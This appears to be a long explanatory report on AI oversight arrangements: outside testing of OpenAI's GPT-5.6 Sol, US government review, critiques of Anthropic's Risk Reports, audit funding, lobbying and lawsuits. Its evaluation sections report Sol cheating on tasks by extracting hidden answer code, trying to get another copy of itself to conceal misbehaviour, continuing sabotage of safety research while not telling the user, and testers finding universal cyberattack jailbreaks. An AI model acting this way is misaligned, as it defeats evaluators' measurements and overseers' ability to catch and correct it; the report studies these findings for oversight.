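| Government testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Models before release, often with safeguards reduced | Taxpayers | The agency decides, within its agreement with the developer | No, though other officials may act on the results |
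| Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports | The report with few or no redactions, and answers to questions | Not specified | Anything that is not confidential | No |
| Evaluators placed inside a company | Logs, internal tools and staff, as far as the agreement allows | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Only if a law or contract says so |
| Auditors of a safety framework | Records of whether the company followed its own procedures | Usually the developer | Depends on the law or contract | No |

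### The outside tests of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of three models, to the public on July 9, 2026. At least seven outside organisations tested its most capable member, Sol.

METR (2026) received access to the final version of Sol, to a version without guardrails, and to the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, meaning how long a person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup, which made the measurement unreliable. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400)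 when it left those attempts out.

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but this independent opinion relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

OpenAI also told the evaluators about incidents from its staff's use of the model, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared these incidents, because the same monitoring might also catch something worse. METR would worry more about a future model with few visible faults, which might have learned to hide them. A test before release cannot settle whether a model is hiding faults, because the evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

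OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's text before publication. Both sides understood informally that the staff would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The summary of METR's work in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the cheating and the failed measurement but leaves out this warning, so an evaluator's own report is worth reading where one exists.

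Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier models. Sol's output raised the possibility of an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI acknowledges that this could mean either that Sol detected the tests less often or that it was less likely to mention them when it did.

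A separate set of testers, four private firms, began testing the safeguards on June 3, about five weeks before the public launch. Unlike a real attacker, they could read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations and see in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. OpenAI says that before launch it fixed everything they found.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had similar access and also saw the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. In every round of testing, it found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one, but the institute expected further testing to find more. OpenAI still launched the model, which may have been reasonable because attackers who know less about the safeguards should need longer to find jailbreaks. Nobody has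 published an estimate of how much longer. The institute could improve the safeguards by reporting its findings, but it could not make OpenAI delay the launch until a round of testing found no jailbreaks.

The institute's researchers also checked whether Sol would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed case when Sol started a task from scratch. When they placed it in a task where sabotage had already begun, it actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs, and in 76% of those it reasoned about the sabotage without telling the user. The low sabotage rates are only moderately reassuring because Sol sometimes recognised that it was being tested.

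### What the US government did about GPT-5.6

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests developers' models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, and its staff can test them in classified settings. The public learns much less about the tests, and Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about them.

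On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for the most capable models. Participating developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other trusted partners. Under the order, nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

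On June 26, before the scheme was ready, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that it did so at the government's request and had told officials of the partners' participation. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that OpenAI described sending names to the government and receiving feedback. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the model went on general sale two days later.

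A White House official disputed that description. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes the official as saying, "No such permission is required or granted," and reports the official's view that the companies alone decide when to release a model. The text of the order supports the official on the law, because it created no power to hold GPT-5.6 back. No other statute or order appears to have required OpenAI to wait. The "clearance" consisted of a request that OpenAI accepted, then tests, then an informal signal that officials had no further objection.

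OpenAI had good reason to accept, though. Two weeks earlier, as the Brennan Center notes, the Commerce Department had used its export-control power against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the executive order left that power in place. CAISI belongs to the same department, so a developer that declines a voluntary test may wonder how the department will respond. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Fortune that the country now has an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. OpenAI said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default.

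The finished scheme has not settled these complaints. A White House official told The Next Web that the framework was complete by the August deadline, but the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government will keep the rest private too. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the scheme. Some secrecy is sensible, because developers could train for a published hacking benchmark and attackers could learn from it what to look for. But a company that fails a secret test cannot easily challenge the result, and customers cannot learn what a pass means.

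The Congressional Research Service also warns that, under any voluntary scheme, major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

### Reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Reviewers can also test the argument a developer builds on its results. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's February 2026 claim that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 of its own employees. The key question was whether the model could, with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

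The lowest answer an employee could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Five people initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it received only summaries of those conversations. METR also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it.

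The reviewers agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report had failed to show it. They relied on their own tests and on the fact that Opus 4.6 had been public for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. METR (2026) says they would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if the original report had been their only evidence. They recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option for a chance below 1%. METR published a second version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the claim about the survey. The review affected how Anthropic described its evidence, but not whether it released the model.

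The review took about nine weeks, from March 6 to publication on May 8. By then Anthropic had the more capable Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive information.

METR (2026) followed a similar pattern with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It read an unredacted copy and reviewed both the February 11 version and a revision that Anthropic sent on March 3. In both cases the company could respond to criticism before the public saw it. This helps to fix errors, but if the reviewer published only the final verdict, readers would learn less about how good the first draft was. METR avoided this by publishing both reviews.

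Anthropic's scaling policy promises formal reviewers more freedom. They may not disclose confidential information, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They must say whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any redacted passage matters to a disagreement. But the policy rarely requires such reviews, so GovAI objects that Anthropic will in effect be "grading its own homework". GovAI also suggests that a commitment to work with outside reviewers could help reviewing organisations develop. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review but had not done so for the August report, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which urges the Trust to request one next time.

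### Inspectors on site and auditors of the rules

An outside evaluator based inside the company could check things that one given only a copy of the model cannot, such as whether the monitoring of staff use catches misbehaviour. Nuclear power has a mature version of this arrangement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two of its own inspectors at each power plant. They can enter without notice, and they move on after at most seven years so that they do not grow too close to the staff. The agency recovers most of its costs through fees on the industry, but the plant's managers cannot choose or dismiss the inspectors.

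An AI evaluator who works in a lab by invitation can observe it as an inspector would but lacks an inspector's rights, so the developer can limit what the evaluator sees or end the visit. Placing evaluators in labs still seems worthwhile, because someone who watches a launch from the inside can notice a missing log or a hurried decision that a finished report would not mention.

Auditors of a safety framework check only whether the company did what it promised. Anthropic says that about once a year it will commission a third party to review whether it followed the main procedures in its scaling policy, and that the review will not judge outcomes. The reviewer could find that Anthropic published a Risk Report late or failed to send it to the trust, but would not assess whether Anthropic was right to place Mythos 5.2 below the automated-research threshold.

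### Legal duties and the Paris Call

The EU Code of Practice contains the most detailed duty to use outside evaluators. For each systemic risk, both the signatory's own staff and qualified independent evaluators must test the model. The independent evaluators need expertise in the risk, adequate information security and a willingness to protect commercial secrets. The signatory must give them enough access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test runs without their permission. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

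A signatory can skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The second is when it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint one. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is practical while so few organisations can do the work, but it also weakens a developer's incentive to help more of them get started. Signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to their models after release, so that testing continues.

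American state laws require less. In California and New York, a large developer can comply by reporting that it used no outside evaluators. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed. Illinois included a yearly audit in its law. California's two auditing laws of September 2026 may make qualified auditors easier to find.

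Another approach is to license private verifiers. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have had a defence in some lawsuits over harm its model caused. This would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient verifier. If a verifier certified an unsafe model, the people it harmed could find it harder to win compensation.

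Governments have also sought voluntary promises. On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, backed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. The tests should cover malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory would list non-sensitive results.

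The promise is weak. The companies agreed to outside testing only "where appropriate", and The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French presidency's announcement mentions no timetable or penalties. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not sign. Britain took part in the meeting and offered its institute's expertise, but is not among the six countries BetaKit lists. The United States and Britain, whose testers examined GPT-5.6, are therefore both outside the agreement. For Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, the call adds little to what the EU Code already requires, though it could matter more if companies outside the Code join later.

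### Who picks and pays the reviewer

A developer that hires its own evaluator can choose a friendly one, limit what it tests and decline to hire it again. The evaluator therefore faces much the same pressure as safety staff who report to the head of research. Refusing payment removes only part of the problem. METR does not charge developers for its evaluations, but it depends on the models and documents they choose to share, and it could lose access to the next model after a harsh report.

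The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 on an experiment with 473 plants. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates in the air, while independent checks found that 59% did. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited cut pollution.

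The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the central fund contributed alone. AI evaluations are also harder to recheck than chimney emissions, and there are too few capable evaluators to assign them at random. Still, a pooled fund looks like the most promising remedy. A handful of large developers could pay into it in proportion to their revenue, and an independent body could choose who tests which model. Developers would have to accept evaluators they did not choose, which they are unlikely to do unless a law or their largest customers require it.

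Accreditation, in which a recognised body checks that evaluators are competent, would help a bank tell a serious tester from a firm that runs a few prompts and issues a badge. But an accredited evaluator can still depend on its client, and the accrediting body would need agreed standards, which do not yet exist for frontier models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, has proposed grading audits by how much assurance they give. The lowest grade roughly matches the limited outside testing that labs arrange today, and the highest would be strong enough to support an international treaty.

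Anthropic's remedy is to let its trust approve the reviewers of its Risk Reports. Reviewers and their superiors may have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationship with anyone there, and they should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income or reputation. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 took a similar step by having a committee of independent directors, instead of the executives, hire a listed company's auditor. The trust's role is weaker because it can reject reviewers but does not choose them. Anthropic could close that gap cheaply by letting the trustees draw up the list of reviewers and giving them a fixed budget for reviews.

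## How does policy work differ from public messaging?

Outside evaluators and auditors check specific claims about a model or a company's controls. AI developers also talk about safety in speeches, essays, advertisements and election campaigns. They often use the same words there as in their formal documents, and the same staff may write both. Regulators and customers therefore need a way to tell which statements will change what the company does.

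### A policy team's tasks

Much policy work begins with a draft law. Someone on the policy team reads it clause by clause to find out which models the law covers, what new duties the company would have, and which phrases are ambiguous. The team then has to tell engineers early enough for them to act. For example, yearly audits in Illinois start in 2028, and the auditors will probably want to see older test records, so engineers need to know during 2027 which records to keep and in what form. If a clause requires something impossible, such as proof that nobody can ever misuse a model, the engineers explain the problem and the policy team proposes better wording to the legislature.

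Policy writers also need to work out usage rules with technical staff. A reviewer cannot tell from a bare ban on "helping with cyberattacks" whether a security firm may ask the model to attack the firm's own server. The writers have to define the forbidden act, list the exceptions and check that the classifiers can recognise both. OpenAI's platform safety teams also enforce the rules they write, so they quickly find out which ones do not work.

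Work on technical standards can lead to a visible change in a product. In May 2024, OpenAI joined the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops an open standard for recording the tools used to make digital content. By February 2025, OpenAI was embedding the standard's labels in all images from its DALL·E 3 model and all videos from Sora. The labels help honest users, but someone who wants to deceive people can remove them.

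Governments often ask for written comments before they make a rule. The most useful comments contain facts that only a developer has, such as how long a dangerous-capability test takes or how often a safeguard blocks harmless requests. Policy staff collect these facts, get the lawyers' approval and file the comments. They also negotiate access for government testers. After OpenAI announced an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) in August 2024, American and British government testers evaluated its o1-preview and o1 models.

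After an incident, the policy team has to work out which officials need an answer, in which countries and by when. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, has sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI about security incidents and privacy policies. Engineers have to supply the logs and lawyers have to check the answers. The policy team tries to make sure the regulator, the victim and the press all get the same account, because a press statement that guesses at the cause may contradict the formal answer a week later.

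### Speeches, essays and campaign money

Public messaging is aimed at voters, customers, investors and possible recruits. A chief executive can give a speech about the dangers of AI without requiring engineers to change their work, and the same is true of advertising. Campaign spending is meant to influence who writes the laws.

Two funding networks fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterm elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, an Anthropic-backed network that favours stricter rules, spent more than $63 million. Ten of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Its higher win rate does not show that it was more persuasive, because it supported many candidates in safe seats.

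Leading the Future's best-known success was in a New York primary in June, when it spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, the architect of the state's RAISE Act. Public First spent $15 million on Bores's side. Sacha Haworth, who runs a campaign group critical of the technology industry, told Wired that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI safety altogether (quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*). If that was the aim, the main effect would be on politicians who never faced its advertisements but decided not to write AI safety bills, and that effect can't be measured.

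### Four questions for telling them apart

These questions help to separate operating work from messaging:

- Who receives the output?
- Can it change a decision about a product?
- Does a particular person or team own it, with a deadline?
- Can an outsider show that it is false, or penalise the company for a breach?

The table applies them to five real items.

| Item | Who receives it | Can it change a product decision? | Owner and deadline | Can an outsider disprove it or penalise a breach? |
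|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Staff, California officials and the public | Yes, because staff have to follow it | Yes, with a yearly review required by law | Yes; California can fine Anthropic up to $1 million per violation |
| Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap | Staff and the public | Yes, through the projects it starts | Anthropic sets the goals and can replace them | Only partly; Anthropic grades itself, with no set penalty for missing a goal |
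| OpenAI's March 2025 proposals to the White House | Federal officials | Only by changing the rules | Yes; comments closed on March 15 | Its factual claims, but not its proposals |
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | General readers | Not directly | No | Hardly; it consists mostly of predictions and opinions |
| Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action in February 2026 | A political group | Only if it helps to change the law | Elections set the timetable | There is no promise to breach |

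Clearly, the compliance framework is operational work, while the essay and the gift are messaging or politics. In the essay, Amodei predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He also says he seldom writes about AI's benefits, partly because companies that do so can sound like propagandists.

The roadmap is harder to classify as policy work or public messaging. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met two of its goals. One was to launch a set of ambitious research projects, and the company then replaced this goal with more detailed ones for those projects. The other was to write an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Anthropic set both goals and judged that it had met them. Starting a project or finishing a report is easy to confirm, but neither shows that anything became safer.

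The retention report still looks like operating work, because it probably contributed to the retention rule that Anthropic imposed with Fable 5 two months later. The roadmap would be better evidence if someone outside the company graded it, perhaps a reviewer approved by Anthropic's trust.

OpenAI's March 2025 response to the White House had an owner, a recipient and a deadline, but it asked other people to act. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) describes the proposal as regulatory relief in exchange for cooperation with the government. The White House's July 2025 plan partly met this request by telling agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money. Many other companies and trade groups had asked for something similar, so OpenAI's influence is unclear.

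### Lobbying

Lobbying falls between operating work and messaging. A lobbyist may explain in one meeting why a reporting deadline is unworkable and repeat an advertising slogan in the next. Lobbyists address officials, who can change every developer's duties at once by changing the law. American law also requires companies to file quarterly reports on their lobbying and penalises those that knowingly fail to do so.

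Lobbying filings show how much a company spent and which bills it discussed, but usually not what it asked for. Exame cautions that they do not show whether the lobbying worked or whether a company supported or opposed a particular clause.

digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which draws on the Financial Times, gives federal lobbying figures for the first half of 2026. Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, found that Meta spent the most of any big technology company in the third quarter. Infobae gives exact third-quarter figures for Anthropic and OpenAI, and UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* gives the usual levels for Google and Microsoft.

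| Company | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Not specified | $5.9 million |
| Google | About $6.5 million | Usually more than $3 million a quarter |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | At least $2 million a quarter since 2021 |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | $1.53 million |

Anthropic and OpenAI spend less on lobbying than the older companies but are catching up fast. In the first half of the year, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending. Anthropic also gave $20 million in campaign money to Public First Action, about three and a half times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026.

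*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog group POGO, puts the combined third-quarter lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. The amounts on the three filings add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia using the tax code's definition of lobbying while the two labs use the one in the lobbying law.

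Anthropic's subjects included the AI provisions of a children's online safety bill, export controls, and a bill to make data centres pay their own electricity costs. OpenAI's included copyright, cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information.

The antitrust request shows how hard it can be to separate safety from self-interest. Developers need to warn each other about new attacks and dangerous model behaviour, but competition law can make lawyers nervous about such conversations. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covers a September lawsuit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. Legal protection would make a joint pause easier to arrange, but overly broad protection could also protect a cartel.

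### Where lobbying and safety commitments meet

Two California bills by state senator Scott Wiener allow a fairly direct comparison, because they would have written into law promises that several labs had already made. The first, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and be able to shut a model down.

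OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that frontier AI rules should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that it only asked the labs to do what they had already committed to do. OpenAI's position was internally consistent, since a company can accept a duty and still want one national rule. But there was no national rule, so in practice the choice was between a state law and no law.

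Anthropic's record is more mixed than its admirers or critics suggest. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) says that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047 and then endorsed "the far weaker SB 53". In July 2024, Anthropic asked for major changes to SB 1047, including removing the state's power to enforce the law before any harm had occurred. But after Wiener accepted many of them, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before it became law.

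Anthropic's support for SB 53 was consistent with its safety commitments, and the bill required little new work from the company because it had already published a framework. OpenAI was less supportive of state regulation in 2025. In August it asked Governor Newsom to treat companies that had signed the EU Code or a federal testing agreement as meeting California's requirements. By 2026 it supported mandatory national rules and four California bills.

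Political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, complicate that change of position. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections) backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as trying to block state AI rules. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* identifies the backer as Brockman rather than OpenAI, which matters because an executive's donation does not bind the company. Still, a state legislator could reasonably wonder whether OpenAI's policy statement or its president's donations were the better guide to the company's intentions.

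OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Daily Caller's request for comment. The Daily Caller cites a New York Times report that Brockman backed out of a further $25 million donation in September. Zac Moffatt, a strategist for Leading the Future, said the group wanted "responsible policies that protect workers, families, and communities". By late October, Sledge (2026) was reporting in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs had changed tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash.

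Public First, a group that Anthropic backs, also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, who won a seat in Congress. The spending fits Anthropic's position on SB 53, but it means a regulated company's money helped elect a lawmaker who may write its next rules, which is a conflict of interest even if those rules are good.

The consumer group Public Citizen makes a broader accusation in *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies had signed a letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks and asking for more government investment. Public Citizen called this hypocritical, saying the industry was fighting to weaken or block safeguards. POGO notes that companies differ on regulation and that some want more oversight, so the accusation fits some signatories much better than others.

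### How a public statement becomes a legal problem

Under American consumer protection law, a company can be liable for public messaging that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. Courts usually excuse vague boasts such as "We care deeply about safety", which are hard to prove false. A statement such as "we tested this model with outside experts before release" carries more legal risk because it makes a specific factual claim that is either true or false.

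A loose promise can become a binding one, as happened with Google. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* reports that the FTC charged Google with deceptively breaching consumers' privacy in 2011. Google settled by accepting an order not to misrepresent its privacy practices. A year later, the FTC charged that Google had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. Because the order was already in force, Google paid a $22.5 million penalty, then a record. It admitted no wrongdoing in either case.

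Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's deceptive and unfair trade practices act. The complaint, from the Florida Department of Legal Affairs, alleges that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and that the product helped mass shooters, encouraged suicide and addicted children. In September, the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI replied that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that safety rules should cover the whole industry, "not just one company". The pause ended on October 1, and the motion was still pending in mid-November.

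### The Public Citizen lawsuit

A lawsuit of November 12, 2026 relies on executives' statements that AI is extremely dangerous, whereas Florida's case is about statements that allegedly made a product sound too safe. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other nonprofits joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division as defendants. The groups ask a San Francisco court to stop the companies from developing or releasing new AI models.

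California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The nonprofits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a harm to the public's health or its enjoyment of property. They cite the executives' warnings as evidence that the companies know about the danger and are continuing anyway. The complaint quotes a 2015 essay in which Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". It also quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly", Elon Musk's talk of "civilization destruction", and Anthropic's warning to investors about uninsurable losses.

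The nonprofits must also show that they are entitled to sue, which under this law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. In 2023, California's Supreme Court ruled that an organisation can meet this test if it diverted staff time to deal with the practice it is challenging. The groups claim they had to move resources away from planned work because of the threat from AI, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News.

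Forecasts are weak evidence for a court order of this size. Altman wrote the essay before OpenAI existed, and a belief that future AI could be catastrophic does not show that a particular product is unsafe today. A judge may also think halting a whole industry is a job for legislators. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports lawyers' doubts about suits over existential risk. The complaint is stronger where it describes past events, including the July attack by OpenAI's agents, which the company discovered only days later. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters.

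Matthew Platkin, the former New Jersey attorney general who filed the suit, said the companies "must match their rhetoric with action" (Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*). That is a fair demand, but if the suit succeeds mainly because of executives' warnings, lawyers could tell executives to stop discussing catastrophic risks in public, and officials would lose an early source of information about them. Judges could reduce this risk by giving more weight to internal test results and incident records than to essays and interviews.

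### Political backlash as a business risk

Anthropic told investors in its October prospectus that its public positions on safety could hurt the business. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes the company's warning of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026), an Italian news article, lists the consequences Anthropic fears, including investigations, harsher enforcement than its competitors face, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. These could affect which models it releases, where it operates and which customers it can serve.

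The prospectus does not name President Trump, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes it fairly clear that he is the person meant. Anthropic also acknowledges that it has backed political groups and expects to continue. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes an Axios report that the company has no plans to change its behaviour.

A long list of risks in a prospectus is partly self-protection, because investors who lose money will find it harder to claim that nobody warned them. Jay Ritter, a specialist in stock market listings, told CBS that companies commonly disclose many risks (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic's section is still unusually long, at 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*).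 The political warning also passes more of the four tests than a speech would, because it has a legally defined audience that can sue over false statements.

### Is safety just marketing?

Lansing describes support for safety and regulation as part of Anthropic's brand. Another part of the accusation is that talk of catastrophe advertises how powerful a product is and may draw attention away from current harms. The Los Angeles Times column notes that Anthropic uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times in its prospectus but cannot assure investors that it will achieve that purpose. Anthropic declined to comment, citing the rules on what a company may say before a listing.

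A reputation for caution is valuable. In an NBC exit poll that NDTV Profit cites, two-thirds of midterm voters said AI would do society more harm than good, so a developer that seems careful may find it easier to recruit researchers and reassure banks.

Anthropic's limits on military use and its data retention rule required more sacrifice than pure marketing should. Neither proves a noble motive, because a company can gain admirers by standing up to a government, and Anthropic later gave way on retention. OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is similarly mixed evidence, since the company gave up a product launch but got some credit for explaining why.

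Safety claims are probably better judged by whether outsiders can check them than by the developer's motives, which outsiders cannot observe and which do not affect how well a safeguard works. A carmaker that advertises a good crash-test score is marketing its car, but buyers can rely on the score if an independent body ran the test. An AI developer that advertises an outside evaluator's findings and links to the full report is doing something similar. Anthropic's founders told investors that the company is "deeply values-driven", but there is no comparable test for that claim.

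## Do these arrangements work in practice?

Nobody has measured whether safety frameworks, audits or review panels make serious accidents at AI developers less likely. Such accidents are rare, and the companies mostly decide for themselves which near misses to publish. The available evidence is ratings of company documents, the incidents of 2026 and promises that companies later rewrote.

### Ratings of the published frameworks

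The most detailed rating, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), covers the safety frameworks of twelve companies that kept their 2024 Seoul promise to publish one. It scores each framework against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. Within each dimension, the researchers weighted the criteria by their own view of what matters most. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm commitments such as "we will" score higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

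Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. These scores are low partly because the researchers chose a standard that no AI company was expected to meet yet. A more useful benchmark is 54%, the score a company would get by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. The gap between best practice and the median is widest in governance, at 75% against 20%. Much of the shortfall is organisational, since steps such as appointing a risk officer don't require a scientific breakthrough.

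Eight of the twelve frameworks scored zero for an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, but the researchers could not tell whether the officer owns the risks or challenges those who do. Seven frameworks scored zero for internal audit, and the best, Microsoft's, scored 50%. Ten scored at least 50% for having a defined procedure to decide whether to go ahead with a model. Companies are better at writing down how they reach a decision than at naming someone independent to question it. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

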